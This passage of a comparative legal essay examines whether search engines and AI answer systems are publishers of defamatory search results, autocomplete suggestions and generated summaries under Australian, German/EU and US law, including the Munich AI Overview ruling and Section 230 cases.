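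Justices Keane and Gordon dissented, and their account of the technology is more convincing. Google continuously crawls the web, gives important pages more attention, identifies pages that appear to be news, and ranks everything by what it predicts the user wants. Gordon called this "the antithesis of passivity". She pointed out that Google had successfully argued in American courts that its rankings involve evaluative judgment, which is hard to reconcile with its claim in Australia that it is indifferent to what people click on. She did not think it mattered that the reader had to take a step to reach the material, since people also have to open a newspaper. Both dissenters thought search engines should be protected from excessive liability through the defences.

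But a search engine can be very active in choosing links without conveying the content of the linked pages. I think most readers would agree that the majority has the better argument on this point, at least where the words around the link are harmless.

UTS (2022) stresses how limited the majority's conclusions in *Defteros* are and how much the five separate judgments differ. Kiefel and Gleeson noted that search results can themselves be defamatory and that this was not such a case. Edelman and Steward recorded that Google undisputedly publishes its own results, and they distinguished that from conveying what is on the linked pages. They also left open how the law treats links that someone has paid Google to promote. None of the judges had to consider a suggestion. The parts of *Duffy* about suggestions and snippets therefore remain intact, while the part about links survives mainly where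 the snippet draws the reader towards the accusation.

### The Australian exemption for search results

Legislation has since superseded some of this case law. In 2024 New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory changed their defamation laws to exempt search engine providers from liability for search results and the pages they link to. The New South Wales exemption, section 10D of the Defamation Act, applies when the provider only supplies an automated process with which users generate the results, even if the provider knows about the libel. It does not cover results that appear or rank higher because someone has paid for them.

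To meet the definition, a search result must do no more than identify a web page, by its title, a link, an extract or an image. That covers ordinary snippets, so a claim like Trkulja's first one would probably fail today in the state where he won it. A suggestion such as "albert yeung triad" falls outside the definition because it doesn't identify any web page. Generated text seems to fall outside it too. An AI Overview may include links that meet the definition, but Google's model composes the sentences rather than extracting them from a page, and a summary that answers the user's question does more than identify a page.

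### When the provider's system composes the sentence

Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot about Dora Quill, and it answers that she was convicted of fraud in 2019. Eady's reasoning, taken literally, protects the provider because no employee took part and the recruiter chose the question. But the provider can only be a facilitator if someone else published the accusation, and here nobody else has made it. In *Metropolitan*, Google's lawyer could argue that the school should pursue the forum's owner, against whom it had already won a default judgment, whereas Quill has nobody else to pursue.

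If a lack of human input is enough to prevent someone from being a publisher in law, a newspaper that had a model write its articles and posted them unread would not be their publisher. An English judge could avoid this odd result without rejecting *Metropolitan*, because Eady accepted that a person who has assumed a general responsibility, like an editor's, may be responsible for words without knowing them. A company that trains a model to answer questions in its own product has arguably assumed such a responsibility, but it is hard to predict whether an English court would agree.

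Beach's reasoning carries over more easily, because the provider built the system to give users answers and it gave one. In Australian law, the intention that matters is the intention to communicate, so it doesn't help the provider much to argue that it meant the system to give true answers and that a false one is a malfunction. A newspaper that prints a false story by mistake still meant to print the story. The newsagent comparison fits less well because a newsagent sells what other people have written, and this difference counts against the provider.

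That difference matters most for innocent dissemination. Under the Victorian statute, as Gordon sets it out, the defence protects a distributor that was not the first to distribute the material, was not its author or originator, and could not exercise editorial control over it before it was first published. A chatbot provider might meet the last condition, because nobody can review each answer in advance, but it would have trouble with the first two. A business that puts another company's model on its website could say that the developer originated the words, but it would still have to explain who distributed them before it did.

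English law has a similar obstacle. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects only a person who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement, and Eady doubted that Google could have met that condition even for a snippet. If the defence is unavailable for generated text, a provider could be liable from its first answer about Dora Quill, before she complains. In *Trkulja* and *Duffy*, Google had to pay only for what happened after a complaint.

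The user's conduct may sometimes protect the provider from liability. If a man with a grudge tells a chatbot to write that Quill is a fraudster, and it does, he has learned nothing about her that he didn't already claim to know. If he then posts the text, he is plainly a publisher, and the provider looks more like a supplier of writing tools. This reasoning doesn't extend to the recruiter, who asked a neutral question and got the accusation from the system.

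A court may have to consider an AI Overview's summary separately from its links. Under *Defteros*, Google would usually not be the publisher of a linked page merely because it supplied the link. But if the summary reads "Yes, Dora Quill was convicted of fraud" and the link beside it leads to a blog that makes the same false claim, the link is no longer a neutral reference. Under Gageler's reasoning about enticement, Google could then be a publisher of the blog post as well as of its own sentence, unless the statutory exemption protects the link.

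## Whose content is it? German and EU law

Under German law, a company can be liable for words because they are its own or because it did too little about someone else's. Most German litigation over search engines, and now over AI Overviews, is about which of these applies, and judges have not had to decide whether a machine can publish.

### Direct infringers, indirect infringers and hosts

A direct infringer is normally liable from the start, but an indirect infringer is usually liable only after notice. Someone can be an indirect infringer merely for supporting or exploiting what an independent third party did, provided they had a legal means of preventing it. On that test alone, almost everyone who runs a website would be an indirect infringer, so judges also ask whether the contributor breached a duty to check the material. They require only checks that the contributor could reasonably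 make.

A search engine operator is a direct infringer only if the content is its own. In BGH (2018), a judgment on search results, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) explained that an operator's own content includes third-party material that it has adopted. An operator adopts material when it visibly takes responsibility for the material's content. Courts judge this from the perspective of a sensible average user, considering all the circumstances, and the BGH added that they should be cautious about finding adoption. For example, a newspaper that prints a reader's letter accusing someone of fraud does not necessarily adopt the accusation, but it does if it repeats the accusation in its own editorial.

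The EU's hosting safe harbour, now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, uses a similar distinction. It replaced a very similar rule from 2000. To keep the protection, a service that knows a user's information is illegal must quickly remove it or block access to it. In a claim for damages, the same applies if the service knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 6 covers only information provided by users, so it doesn't protect a service for what it has written itself.

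Even a genuine host can face an injunction in Germany despite the safe harbour. Article 6(4) lets courts order a service to end or prevent a violation, and the judges in LG München I read this as covering the injunctions that claimants seek in personality cases. The safe harbour is a greater obstacle to claimants who want money.

The EU Court of Justice added a further condition in *Google France* (2010). Advertisers had bought other companies' trade marks, including Louis Vuitton's, as keywords so that their advertisements appeared in searches for those brands. The court held that a service keeps the protection only if its role is neutral, meaning that its conduct is technical, automatic and passive, and that it neither knows about nor controls the data it stores. Google did not lose its neutrality merely because advertisers paid it or because its system matched their keywords to searches,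 but its role in drafting an advertisement's text was relevant. That role was a side issue in 2010, but it matters much more when Google's system drafts the whole text.

An automated system isn't necessarily neutral, because it can process data actively without any human involvement. The BGH described autocomplete this way three years later.

### Autocomplete: Google's own content, but only after notice

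In May 2010, a man the judgment calls R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He was the founder and chairman of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing. He said he had no connection with either term, and no search result suggested that he did. He and the company sued, but two Cologne courts dismissed the claim. The appeal judges thought a suggestion meant only that other people had typed these words together, or that the words appeared somewhere in the linked pages. They concluded that R.S. had to accept the suggestions because this was true.

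The BGH overturned this on 14 May 2013 in *Google "Autocomplete"*, case VI ZR 269/12. The court reasoned that users don't expect a search engine to offer them random words. Google designs the function to be useful, and it proposes frequent combinations because experience shows that these often reflect a real connection. A user who sees "R.S. Betrug" will therefore assume, or at least think it possible, that R.S. has something to do with fraud. The judges concluded that the suggestions expressed a factual link between him and the two terms. "Betrug" was specific enough for this because ordinary readers, even if they don't have the exact criminal offence in mind, understand it at least as taking advantage of someone in a morally reprehensible way.

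The judges then attributed this statement to Google, because its program, rather than a third party, had evaluated users' searches and formed the pairings. R.S. was complaining about Google's own information, not somebody else's information that Google had transmitted or stored, so the German version of the hosting safe harbour did not apply. The judges cited *Google France* as a different kind of case, because Google's role in autocomplete was not purely technical, automatic and passive.

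The BGH applied a less strict standard to Google than a newspaper faces for its own articles, where liability follows immediately. It reasoned that Google had done nothing wrong by developing and using the software, since this was a lawful business activity and damaging pairings arose only when users searched in a certain way. Google could be blamed only for an omission, namely not taking enough precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the function impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. A filter might work for a category such as child pornography, but no filter could catch every conceivable violation of personality rights. Google therefore had to act only once it knew of a violation, and it then also had to prevent the same violation in future.

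The law firm Fieldfisher welcomed the ruling and compared its result with that of *Google France*. In both cases the service can wait until somebody complains, but the BGH reached this result by refusing Google the safe harbour and then limiting its duties under German law. WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a case summary from Stanford, reports both that Google is a creator of content and that it need not check every suggested term in advance. A German court can thus treat words as the operator's own and still require notice before holding it liable, and it could do the same for generated text.

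The case went back to Cologne, where the appeal judges applied the notice rule and granted only part of the claim. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries*, reports that the chairman had emailed Google about "Scientology" on 4 May 2010. Google replied nine days later that the suggestions arose automatically and that it could not meet individual requests to change them. On 8 April 2014 the judges granted an injunction for "Scientology". They refused one for "Betrug", which Google had removed quickly, and refused compensation because Google's fault was not serious enough.

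A partial correction did not satisfy the duty. In another Cologne case, from November 2014, Google had changed the suggestions after a complaint, but the old ones came back if the user typed the letter "b" after the first search word. The regional court considered this unlawful as well, according to LHR, the claimant's law firm.

### Search results: notice of an obvious violation

In the 2018 case, VI ZR 489/16, the claimants worked in IT services and had become involved in a bitter dispute over an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop linking to pages that insulted them, filter future results, disclose who had written the pages and pay compensation. Google had removed several links when they complained. The court rejected all their claims.

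The linked pages were not Google's own content. Other people had put them online, and Google did not adopt them by crawling and indexing them. Google could still be an indirect infringer, but the BGH gave it lighter duties than a host. A host can usually forward a complaint to the user who wrote the post and ask for a response, whereas a search engine has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages it lists. If it were liable whenever it guessed wrong, it would tend to delete links when in doubt, and lawful pages would become practically impossible to find. Deleting a link also hides the whole article, including the parts that nobody objected to.

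An operator therefore has to act only when it has learned from a specific complaint of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges' examples included child pornography, incitement to violence against people, hate speech and obvious confusion of one person with another. A final court judgment against the author is also enough. The insults in this case were harsh, but they had some connection to an actual dispute, so they weren't obviously illegal.

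For autocomplete, in contrast, the 2013 judgment did not require the violation to be obvious. This difference matters mainly when someone denies an accusation and the operator can't tell who is right, as is usual in defamation disputes.

### Munich: an answer that no linked page contained

In the Munich case, a search on 20 January 2026 combined the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the suggested word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes) and described the shop as one that "is known for dubious business practices", as translated by PPC Land, a marketing news site. A second search six days later produced a different text that also began with "Ja". Both texts listed features of the supposed scam and ended with advice for customers.

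The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers repeated the complaint through its online form. On 10 February the overview was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

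Google argued that it had only summarised third parties' information and was at most an indirect infringer. The judges disagreed (judgment of 28 May 2026, case 26 O 869/26). They considered the overview Google's own statement, partly because the system had put the results into its own words and given them a structure that no linked page had. It had answered the query with a yes, collected the typical features of the scam and added recommendations. The judges also found that Google had to accept responsibility for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

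The judges gave the most weight to the invented claims about the connection with the other firms and the frequent changes of name. In their view, if nobody else had made these claims, Google could not be displaying a third party's content.

The suggested query played only a small part in this reasoning. Google objected that the injunction did not specify a search query. The judges replied that it did not need to, partly because Google's own program had proposed the query, but they expressly did not base liability on the suggestion. The suggestion does weaken an argument Google might otherwise have had, that the user introduced the accusation by asking about a scam.

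### How the Munich judges distinguished the two precedents

In paragraphs 37 to 46, the judges began with the BGH's decision on search results. They accepted its main reason for keeping search engines' duties light, which was that nobody could use the web sensibly without them. But they reasoned that ordinary links already make the web usable, and that an AI Overview is an additional convenience. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

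This argument from necessity is weaker than it looks, because people can also search without autocomplete, and the BGH still allowed Google to wait for a complaint before acting on a suggestion. A better reason is that Google can check an AI Overview. In 2018 the BGH was concerned that an operator could not investigate a stranger's article without contacting its author. Google can check an overview for invented claims without contacting anybody, because it only has to compare the text with the pages it is based on, and it has both. The judges noted that Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained.

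Comparing the overview with the law firm's article would have revealed that the article never mentioned the publishers. But if the article had made false claims about them, an overview that repeated those claims would have passed the check.

The judges distinguished autocomplete more briefly. They reasoned that the BGH had dealt with a search suggestion, whereas here Google's system had weighed and evaluated the results and formulated an answer instead of a question. This is intuitively right but doesn't quite fit the earlier judgment, in which the BGH had treated the suggestion as a statement of fact, not merely a question. The cases differ more clearly in how much of the statement comes from users. "R.S. Betrug" appeared because people had searched for it, and the BGH relied on this when it described Google's fault as an omission. Users may have searched for "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche"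 too, but they did not supply the links to other firms, the changing names or the advice.

Google also argued that users could see from the links that the information came from third parties, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. German press law has a rule for people who read only the front page. It makes a publisher liable for what a self-contained headline states, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges applied this rule to the overview because it was understandable on its own and contained no indication that it might be unreliable. They added that the function would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

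Finally, the judges pointed to a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over statements those owners had never made. If Google had to react only to obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. Dora Quill would face the same problem in England if a chatbot invented a conviction for her and its provider counted as a mere facilitator.

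### What the judgment leaves open

In paragraph 45 the judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. They did not decide this, because nobody disputed that the publishers had complained. They rejected only the narrower rule from 2018, under which the violation would have to be obvious.

The headnotes, which an editor wrote, omit this reservation and state simply that the operator is liable as a direct infringer for false AI Overviews. The judges' own conclusion in paragraph 47 is also broad, denying Google both the hosting safe harbour and the notice-and-takedown privilege for search engines. But the reservation makes it less certain than the headnotes suggest that Google could have faced an injunction over the first overview, before any complaint. The 2013 judgment shows that classifying the words as Google's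 own does not settle that question.

The judgment is also broader than many reports of it suggest, because it is not limited to invented statements. Some of the accusations, for example that the publisher did not unlock digital content that customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. The judges held that Google had adopted these claims by using them to write its own text, which did not appear in that form in any review. Because the accusations were damaging, Google had to show that they were credible, and anonymous reviews were not enough. The court's reasoning is still most convincing for invented statements.

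There is also some tension in how the judges treated the overview as speech. They classified its opening sentence as an opinion and attributed it to Google, but gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the sentence and nobody at Google held that opinion. Google might reasonably object that the judges treated the words as its own when assigning liability but hardly did so when deciding how much protection they deserved. The judges could reply that a company can be responsible for its product's output without believing it. They also gave a more conventional reason, that the opinion rested on untrue facts, which would probably have been enough.

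According to Tech Times, Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal against the interim injunction, but PPC Land's later analysis of the written reasons still described the judgment as open to appeal. The interim proceedings cannot go beyond the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the BGH may reach a related question sooner through another case. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar responsibility on unfair competition law and, according to Vetrugno, allowed an appeal to the BGH.

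### Kiel, Hamburg and Frankfurt

Courts had already ruled on automated statements in easier cases. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel (6 O 151/23) ruled on a business information site whose software read official register notices and assigned them to company profiles. The software assigned one notice to the wrong company, so the site falsely reported that this company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court treated the operator as a direct infringer because it had deliberately used the software to produce and publish the entries.

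The Kiel software made a mistake similar to the one in Munich, although it did not compose an answer as a language model does. Both systems attached information about one business to another. The original notice in Kiel was correct and became false only when the operator assigned it to the wrong business. An operator that only copied a false notice from the register would have a better argument that the content was somebody else's.

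The Hamburg case concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also posts replies on the social network X as @grok. One reply in German contained the claim that Campact, a campaigning association, received public money, which was untrue according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. Campact found the exchange because anyone on X could read it, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains. On 23 September 2025, the regional court prohibited xAI from spreading the claim through the account.

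This case was easier than one about a private chat because the post appeared on a public account under the product's own name, much like a company's press statement, and Campact could show exactly what people could read. A false answer in a private conversation would raise the same question about whose content it is, but the person or group it concerned might never learn of it. The Hamburg order, like the Munich judgment, is only interim relief.

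A surgeon sued Google in Frankfurt under competition law over an AI Overview. On 10 September 2025 the regional court accepted in principle that an objectively wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but it dismissed the claim because it found that the summary was not false. Its comments on liability were therefore unnecessary to the result, and a later court can ignore them more easily than a ruling that decided a case. According to PPC Land, the Munich case had the documented falsehood that the Frankfurt case lacked.

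Vetrugno regards the courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging on one position from different areas of law. But the list omits a Berlin judgment, issued four days after Munich's, in which the judges described the same Google product in almost the opposite way.

### The objection from Berlin

A distributor of branded perfumes sued for trade mark infringement and unfair competition over AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations, known in German as "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), of its perfumes. It also challenged similar answers in Google's AI Mode, where users can ask follow-up questions. In LG Berlin II (2026), the regional court rejected the whole application on 1 June.

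The judges thought that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results. Such a user understands that the AI summarises relevant pages, and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. The many links, snippets and preview images make this clear, so Google does not have to distance itself from the text. The judges also didn't think that Google controlled what the text said. In their view, the answer depended only on which information published by third parties matched the user's query, according to patterns the AI had recognised. Google had merely created the technical conditions for displaying it.

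This is the best objection to the Munich reasoning, because it applies the BGH's own test. Adoption depends on whether a sensible user would think the operator has visibly taken responsibility for the content, and courts are supposed to be cautious about finding it. The Munich judges quoted that test but relied mainly on how the text was produced, which is a separate question. The law firm Grünecker's commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) adds that search engines have always used automated processes to rank, organise and present information. The firm doubts that a summary should become the provider's content merely because it is in natural language, and warns that providers might block too much if they were liable for every generated response.

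Adoption is only one way in which content can become an operator's own. A court needs that test when an operator passes on someone else's statement. In 2013 the BGH did not ask whether Google had adopted the suggestion about R.S., because no third party had paired the terms. Likewise, when an AI overview associates a publisher with firms that no source connects with it, there is no earlier statement to adopt. A user may believe that the claim comes from the linked pages, but Google's own text and links caused that mistake, and it is odd for Google to benefit from it.

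The Berlin court's description of the technology also can't be right for the Munich facts. If an overview's content depended only on what third parties had published, it could not include a claim that none of them had published. The judges in the perfume case did not have to address this, because nobody complained of an invented statement. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the Berlin texts added little to what the ordinary results showed, and the two judgments are "not necessarily contradictory".

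The legal question was different, too. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and *Google France* had already established that Google does not do so merely by letting advertisers book a brand as a keyword. A user who reads about imitation perfumes is unlikely to think that Google sells them. A court can consistently hold that Google makes statements about publishers but does not advertise perfume. The perfume distributor had also made clear that it was not complaining of a failure to act after notice, so that issue did not come up.

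But the trade mark setting doesn't fully resolve the conflict. The Berlin judges wrote in general terms that Google does not present the texts as its own content, and there is some support for the opposite view even within trade mark law. In *goFit* (2018), the BGH followed its autocomplete judgment and held that the operator of a platform's internal search engine itself uses a business name when its system suggests the name based on earlier searches. The Berlin judges distinguished another BGH decision about a platform's internal search but did not discuss *goFit*.

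Over-removal is also less of a danger than it was in 2018. If Google deletes a link, an entire article may become impossible to find, but if it corrects or withholds an overview, users can still read the pages in the results underneath. Google might stop generating overviews about companies with many complaints, and readers would lose a convenient summary of information that may be true and useful, but that is a much smaller loss than losing access to the sources.

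Grünecker finds more support for the Berlin court in an EU code of practice on AI transparency, which does not treat providers as having authored everything their models produce. But the code isn't binding, and it concerns what providers should disclose and how they should manage risks. The Munich judges noted that even the EU's AI Act leaves claims under national law unaffected.

The objection is strongest when the overview accurately reports sources that are wrong. Suppose a blog falsely claims that Dora Quill was convicted of fraud, and the overview reads "According to one blog, Quill was convicted of fraud", with a link. Quill can sue the blogger, so there is no gap in protection, and comparing the overview with the blog would reveal no error. The Munich passage about customer reviews suggests that Google might still be liable if its system put the accusation into its own words. The Berlin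 judges would probably regard the sentence as an ordinary search result in a new format. Under the BGH's approach to autocomplete, which offers a compromise, the sentence would be Google's own, but Google would have to act only after Quill complained, whether or not the falsehood was obvious.

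## Section 230 and search engines

American judges also ask whose words a search engine is showing, but the answer matters more than it does in Germany. If the words came from somebody else, the search engine can usually leave them up after a complaint without becoming liable. If the words are its own, Section 230 does not protect it, and the claim continues under ordinary defamation law.

### The words of the statute

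Under Section 230(c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" on the internet. Section 230(e)(3) bars state-law claims that conflict with Section 230, so the federal statute can defeat a defamation claim.

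Richardson (2022), in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P*, a decision of the federal appeals court known as the Fourth Circuit, divides the sentence into three conditions. A defendant has to meet all of them:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

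Search engines easily meet the first condition, because the definition covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server. A defamation claim nearly always meets the second, because it seeks to hold the defendant liable for publishing a false statement. The dispute is therefore mostly about the third, where the words "another" and "in part" are important. A company that runs a service can also be a content provider, and it has no protection for information it was partly responsible for creating or developing.

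The creator of a sentence is easy to identify when an employee typed it. "Development" is harder to define, because every search engine cuts, ranks and reformats what it finds. Section 230 would protect almost no one if all of that counted as development, but the words "in part" would have little effect if none of it did.

### From Zeran to material contribution

The broad reading of the statute began with *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997. An unidentified AOL user had posted messages that made Kenneth Zeran appear to be selling tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran sued AOL for negligence because it had been slow to remove the messages. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim and held that Section 230 bars any lawsuit over a publisher's usual editorial decisions, such as whether to carry, delay, remove or "alter" a post. The judges reasoned that no service could screen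 millions of posts, and that a service facing liability for each post would restrict what people could say.

Zeran also argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a newsagent or a library, and that a distributor becomes liable once it knows about a libel. The court held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 bars it too. Notice, which mattered so much in Australia and Germany, therefore makes no difference under Section 230. Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court has questioned this part of *Zeran*. Richardson acknowledged the criticism but did not reconsider the rule, because neither side in *Henderson* had challenged it.

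*Zeran* does not explain how far a service can "alter" a text before the result becomes its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set a test in *Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one, and it required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. Housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The court held that a website develops content if it contributes materially to what allegedly makes that content unlawful. The site therefore had no protection for its compulsory questions, but it was protected for what users wrote in an open comments box.

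Judge Alex Kozinski gave an example in that opinion that is useful for thinking about snippets. A website that trims a user's message for length keeps its protection. But if it removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal an artwork, it is responsible for the resulting libel.

The Sixth Circuit adopted the same test in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), a case about a gossip site whose operator chose which user submissions to publish and added his own remarks. The court distinguished the steps needed to display a text from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable". It also refused to treat the operator as a developer of users' posts merely because he had endorsed them. Under German law, by contrast, an operator that visibly adopts someone else's accusation can be liable for it as its own.

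McKeown (2016) noted in *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc* that other federal appeals courts have generally accepted the test. A judge applies it by identifying what makes the content unlawful and then asking who supplied that part.

### Snippets, stars and map pins

Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found an entry from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarises court opinions. The snippet read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". He had never been involved in an indecency case. The sheet had listed his lawsuit immediately after someone else's indecency case, as anyone who clicked the link could see. O'Kroley, who had no lawyer, sued Google and several others for $19.2 trillion.

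In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc*, Sutton (2016) wrote for the Sixth Circuit and upheld the dismissal. Google had removed some spaces, changed the font and kept the result up after O'Kroley complained, all of which Sutton considered ordinary editorial work. O'Kroley had a better argument about the ellipsis that joined two entries in the result. The entries were harmless on the full page and linked him to a crime only in the shortened version, so whoever had joined them was arguably responsible for the libel. Sutton rejected this argument because Google hadn't added the ellipsis, which was already in the Advance Sheet's own preview.

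The decision is therefore narrower than it first appears. If Google's program had joined the two entries itself, Google could still have argued that the cut was an automated editorial act, but it could not have blamed the source. The same problem would arise if a search engine shortened a newspaper's notice of a lecture to "Dora Quill ... fraud", removing the words that made the notice harmless, much as the editor in Kozinski's example removes the word "not". Google could reply that Kozinski was describing an edit made to create a libel, and that a snippet program has no such aim. But under the material contribution test, the question is who is responsible for what makes the text unlawful, and in this example it is hard to see how that could be the newspaper.

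Douglas Kimzey, a locksmith near Seattle, sued the review site Yelp over a review by "Sarah K", a customer who had given his business one star and warned others to avoid it. Kimzey, who also had no lawyer, argued that Yelp was the author of the rating because it had designed the stars and chosen their colour, and that it had turned the review into its own advertisement by sending it to Google. McKeown rejected both arguments. Yelp's system reduces users' ratings to a single figure, which she still regarded as the users' data, and she wrote that the stars did "absolutely nothing to enhance the defamatory sting of the message". She rejected the argument about Google because showing a review in more places doesn't change who wrote it.

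McKeown worried that claimants could describe almost any display of a text as "creation by transformation". The concern is reasonable, since a website can't show a review without choosing a format. Her ruling does allow a little novelty, because an average may be a figure that no reviewer gave. If one customer gives a business five stars and another gives it one, the site will show three. But the system calculates that figure entirely from the ratings and adds no claim about what the business did.

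Map pins are a harder case because the search engine may have to choose a location that nobody gave it. In *Marshall's Locksmith*, 14 locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over "scam" competitors. These competitors created hundreds or thousands of websites with false addresses and local phone numbers to seem nearby. The companies alleged that the search engines knew about this and flooded their results with the false listings so that honest locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be seen.

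Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Garland (2019) upheld the dismissal of these claims in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC*. The locksmith companies' lawyer conceded that Section 230 protected a search engine that merely republished a scammer's website. Garland thought turning an exact street address into a map pin was no different, since the engine only presented the same information in another form. But some of the websites gave only a service area, such as greater Washington, and a phone number with a local area code. The companies said the engines then placed the pin "arbitrarily" somewhere in that area.

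Garland held that Section 230 covered a pin at a particular street corner, even though the pin is more specific than "we serve the Washington area." He reasoned that the scammers' information limited where the pin could go, and that the engines used a neutral algorithm that treated honest and dishonest locksmiths the same. The companies had more or less admitted that the algorithm was neutral by alleging that the scammers "tricked" Google.

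The first reason is better than the second, because it follows the words of the statute. A program can treat everyone alike and still produce a false statement that nobody gave it, for example by attaching one person's conviction to everybody with the same name. The business information site in Kiel made a similar mistake when its software assigned a true notice to the wrong company. It would be strange to hold that somebody else provided the false statement merely because the software was equally likely to make one about anyone.

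Garland limited the ruling in a footnote, which said the court was not holding "that § 230 protects all information derived from third-party information". At the hearing, the search companies had suggested that they would be immune even if they entirely made up locksmiths' addresses. He rejected this "remarkable suggestion" because nobody else would have provided such an address. The locksmith companies also alleged that the search companies altered results by hand to raise their own profits, but the locksmiths did not pursue this on appeal, so the court never ruled on it.

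Ordinary search results remain well protected. Goldman reports two 2025 rulings in Google's favour in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. A federal court in California ruled on a claim over images in search results, and a state court in Illinois ruled on a claim over articles and pictures that appeared in searches for the claimant's name.

### Suggestions

Suggestions fit the statute less comfortably, because they come from what people typed into a search box and nobody posted them.

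In *Obado v. Magedson*, a federal trial court in New Jersey gave the most direct ruling among these cases. Two people had written blog posts about Dennis Obado, who sued nearly twenty defendants, including Google and Yahoo, for $500 million. He complained about links to the posts and about suggested search terms such as "Dennis Obado and criminal". Judge Pisano dismissed all of his claims on 31 July 2014. He reasoned that an automatically generated search term "indicates only that other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with particular words.

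That statement is about what a suggestion means. It closely resembles the Cologne appeal judges' view, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had rejected the year before. The question under Section 230 is who provided the words, and the statement doesn't fully answer it.

Pisano had quoted the phrase from a trial court's decision in *Stayart v. Google*. Beverly Stayart, a genealogist and animal rights campaigner in Wisconsin, had objected that Google suggested "bev stayart levitra" in response to her name (Levitra is a drug for erectile dysfunction). She argued that Google was using her name commercially without her consent, contrary to Wisconsin law, and did not claim defamation. Williams (2013), in *Stayart v. Google Inc*, upheld the dismissal for the Seventh Circuit on grounds unrelated to Section 230. The court held that Stayart had made the phrase a matter of public interest by suing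 Yahoo over it a few months earlier, and that the connection between her name and Google's advertising revenue was only incidental. The Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal in a one-line order, *Stayart v. Google, Inc* (2013), which doesn't endorse any lower court's reasoning.

Obado also appealed, and the Third Circuit affirmed Pisano's decision in *Obado v. Magedson* (2015). Its short opinion does not mention suggestions and is marked as not precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it. No federal appeals court appears to have held in a binding opinion that Section 230 covers a suggestion. Lawyers who argue that it does rely mainly on trial court decisions and on analogies with snippets and ratings.

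The analogy with ratings is strong when many people have typed the whole phrase, because the engine then counts what users have entered and displays the most common result, much as Yelp does with stars. The analogy is weaker when the engine has put the phrase together itself, as Google's can do for rare searches. If nobody ever typed "Dora Quill fraud", and the engine added the last word because it often follows other accountants' names, users supplied the words but not the pairing that harms her. Garland might have replied that users' searches still limited the result, but his footnote leaves room for a judge to disagree.

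The word "provided" also poses a problem. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit thought that Section 230 applied only to information that a third party had provided for use on the internet. Richardson cites that passage in a footnote without deciding the issue. A claimant could argue that people who type a private query are asking Google a question, not giving it something to publish. Google could answer that they typed the query into an internet service, and that the statute doesn't require them to have expected an audience. Neither Pisano nor Williams discussed this.

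Popyer (2016), a law student writing in a Cardozo School of Law journal, accepted that a court could reasonably find that search engines take part in the "creation and development" of suggestions. Popyer still argued for protection, because Google would otherwise have to rework autocomplete or abandon it. That prediction looks too pessimistic, since Google has kept autocomplete in Germany, where it has a duty to act after notice. An American judge could not easily choose the same compromise, because under *Zeran* a complaint doesn't remove Section 230 protection. If a suggestion counts as Google's own content, it has no such protection even before a complaint, though a claimant would still have to prove fault.

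A related ruling concerns Google's advertising system, which had suggested the trade mark "styrotrim" as a keyword to businesses that might compete with the mark's owner. According to EFF, the judge applied Section 230 because the tool only helped advertisers to refine their own content and left the choice to them. This reasoning helps Google less with autocomplete, because a search suggestion can damage someone's reputation as soon as another person reads it, whereas a keyword has no effect until an advertiser adopts it.

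### Rewritten criminal records

The clearest limit on search engines' protection comes from a case about PublicData.com, which was not a search engine but a site that sold information about individuals. The claimants alleged that it supplied 50 million searches and reports a year, some to employers checking job applicants. It collected public records and put them into its own format. According to the complaint, it replaced identifying details about criminal charges with "internally created summaries". It did not look for mistakes or correct them on request. Robert McBride was not hired for a job after the employer obtained a report that gave a misleading and incomplete account of his criminal history.

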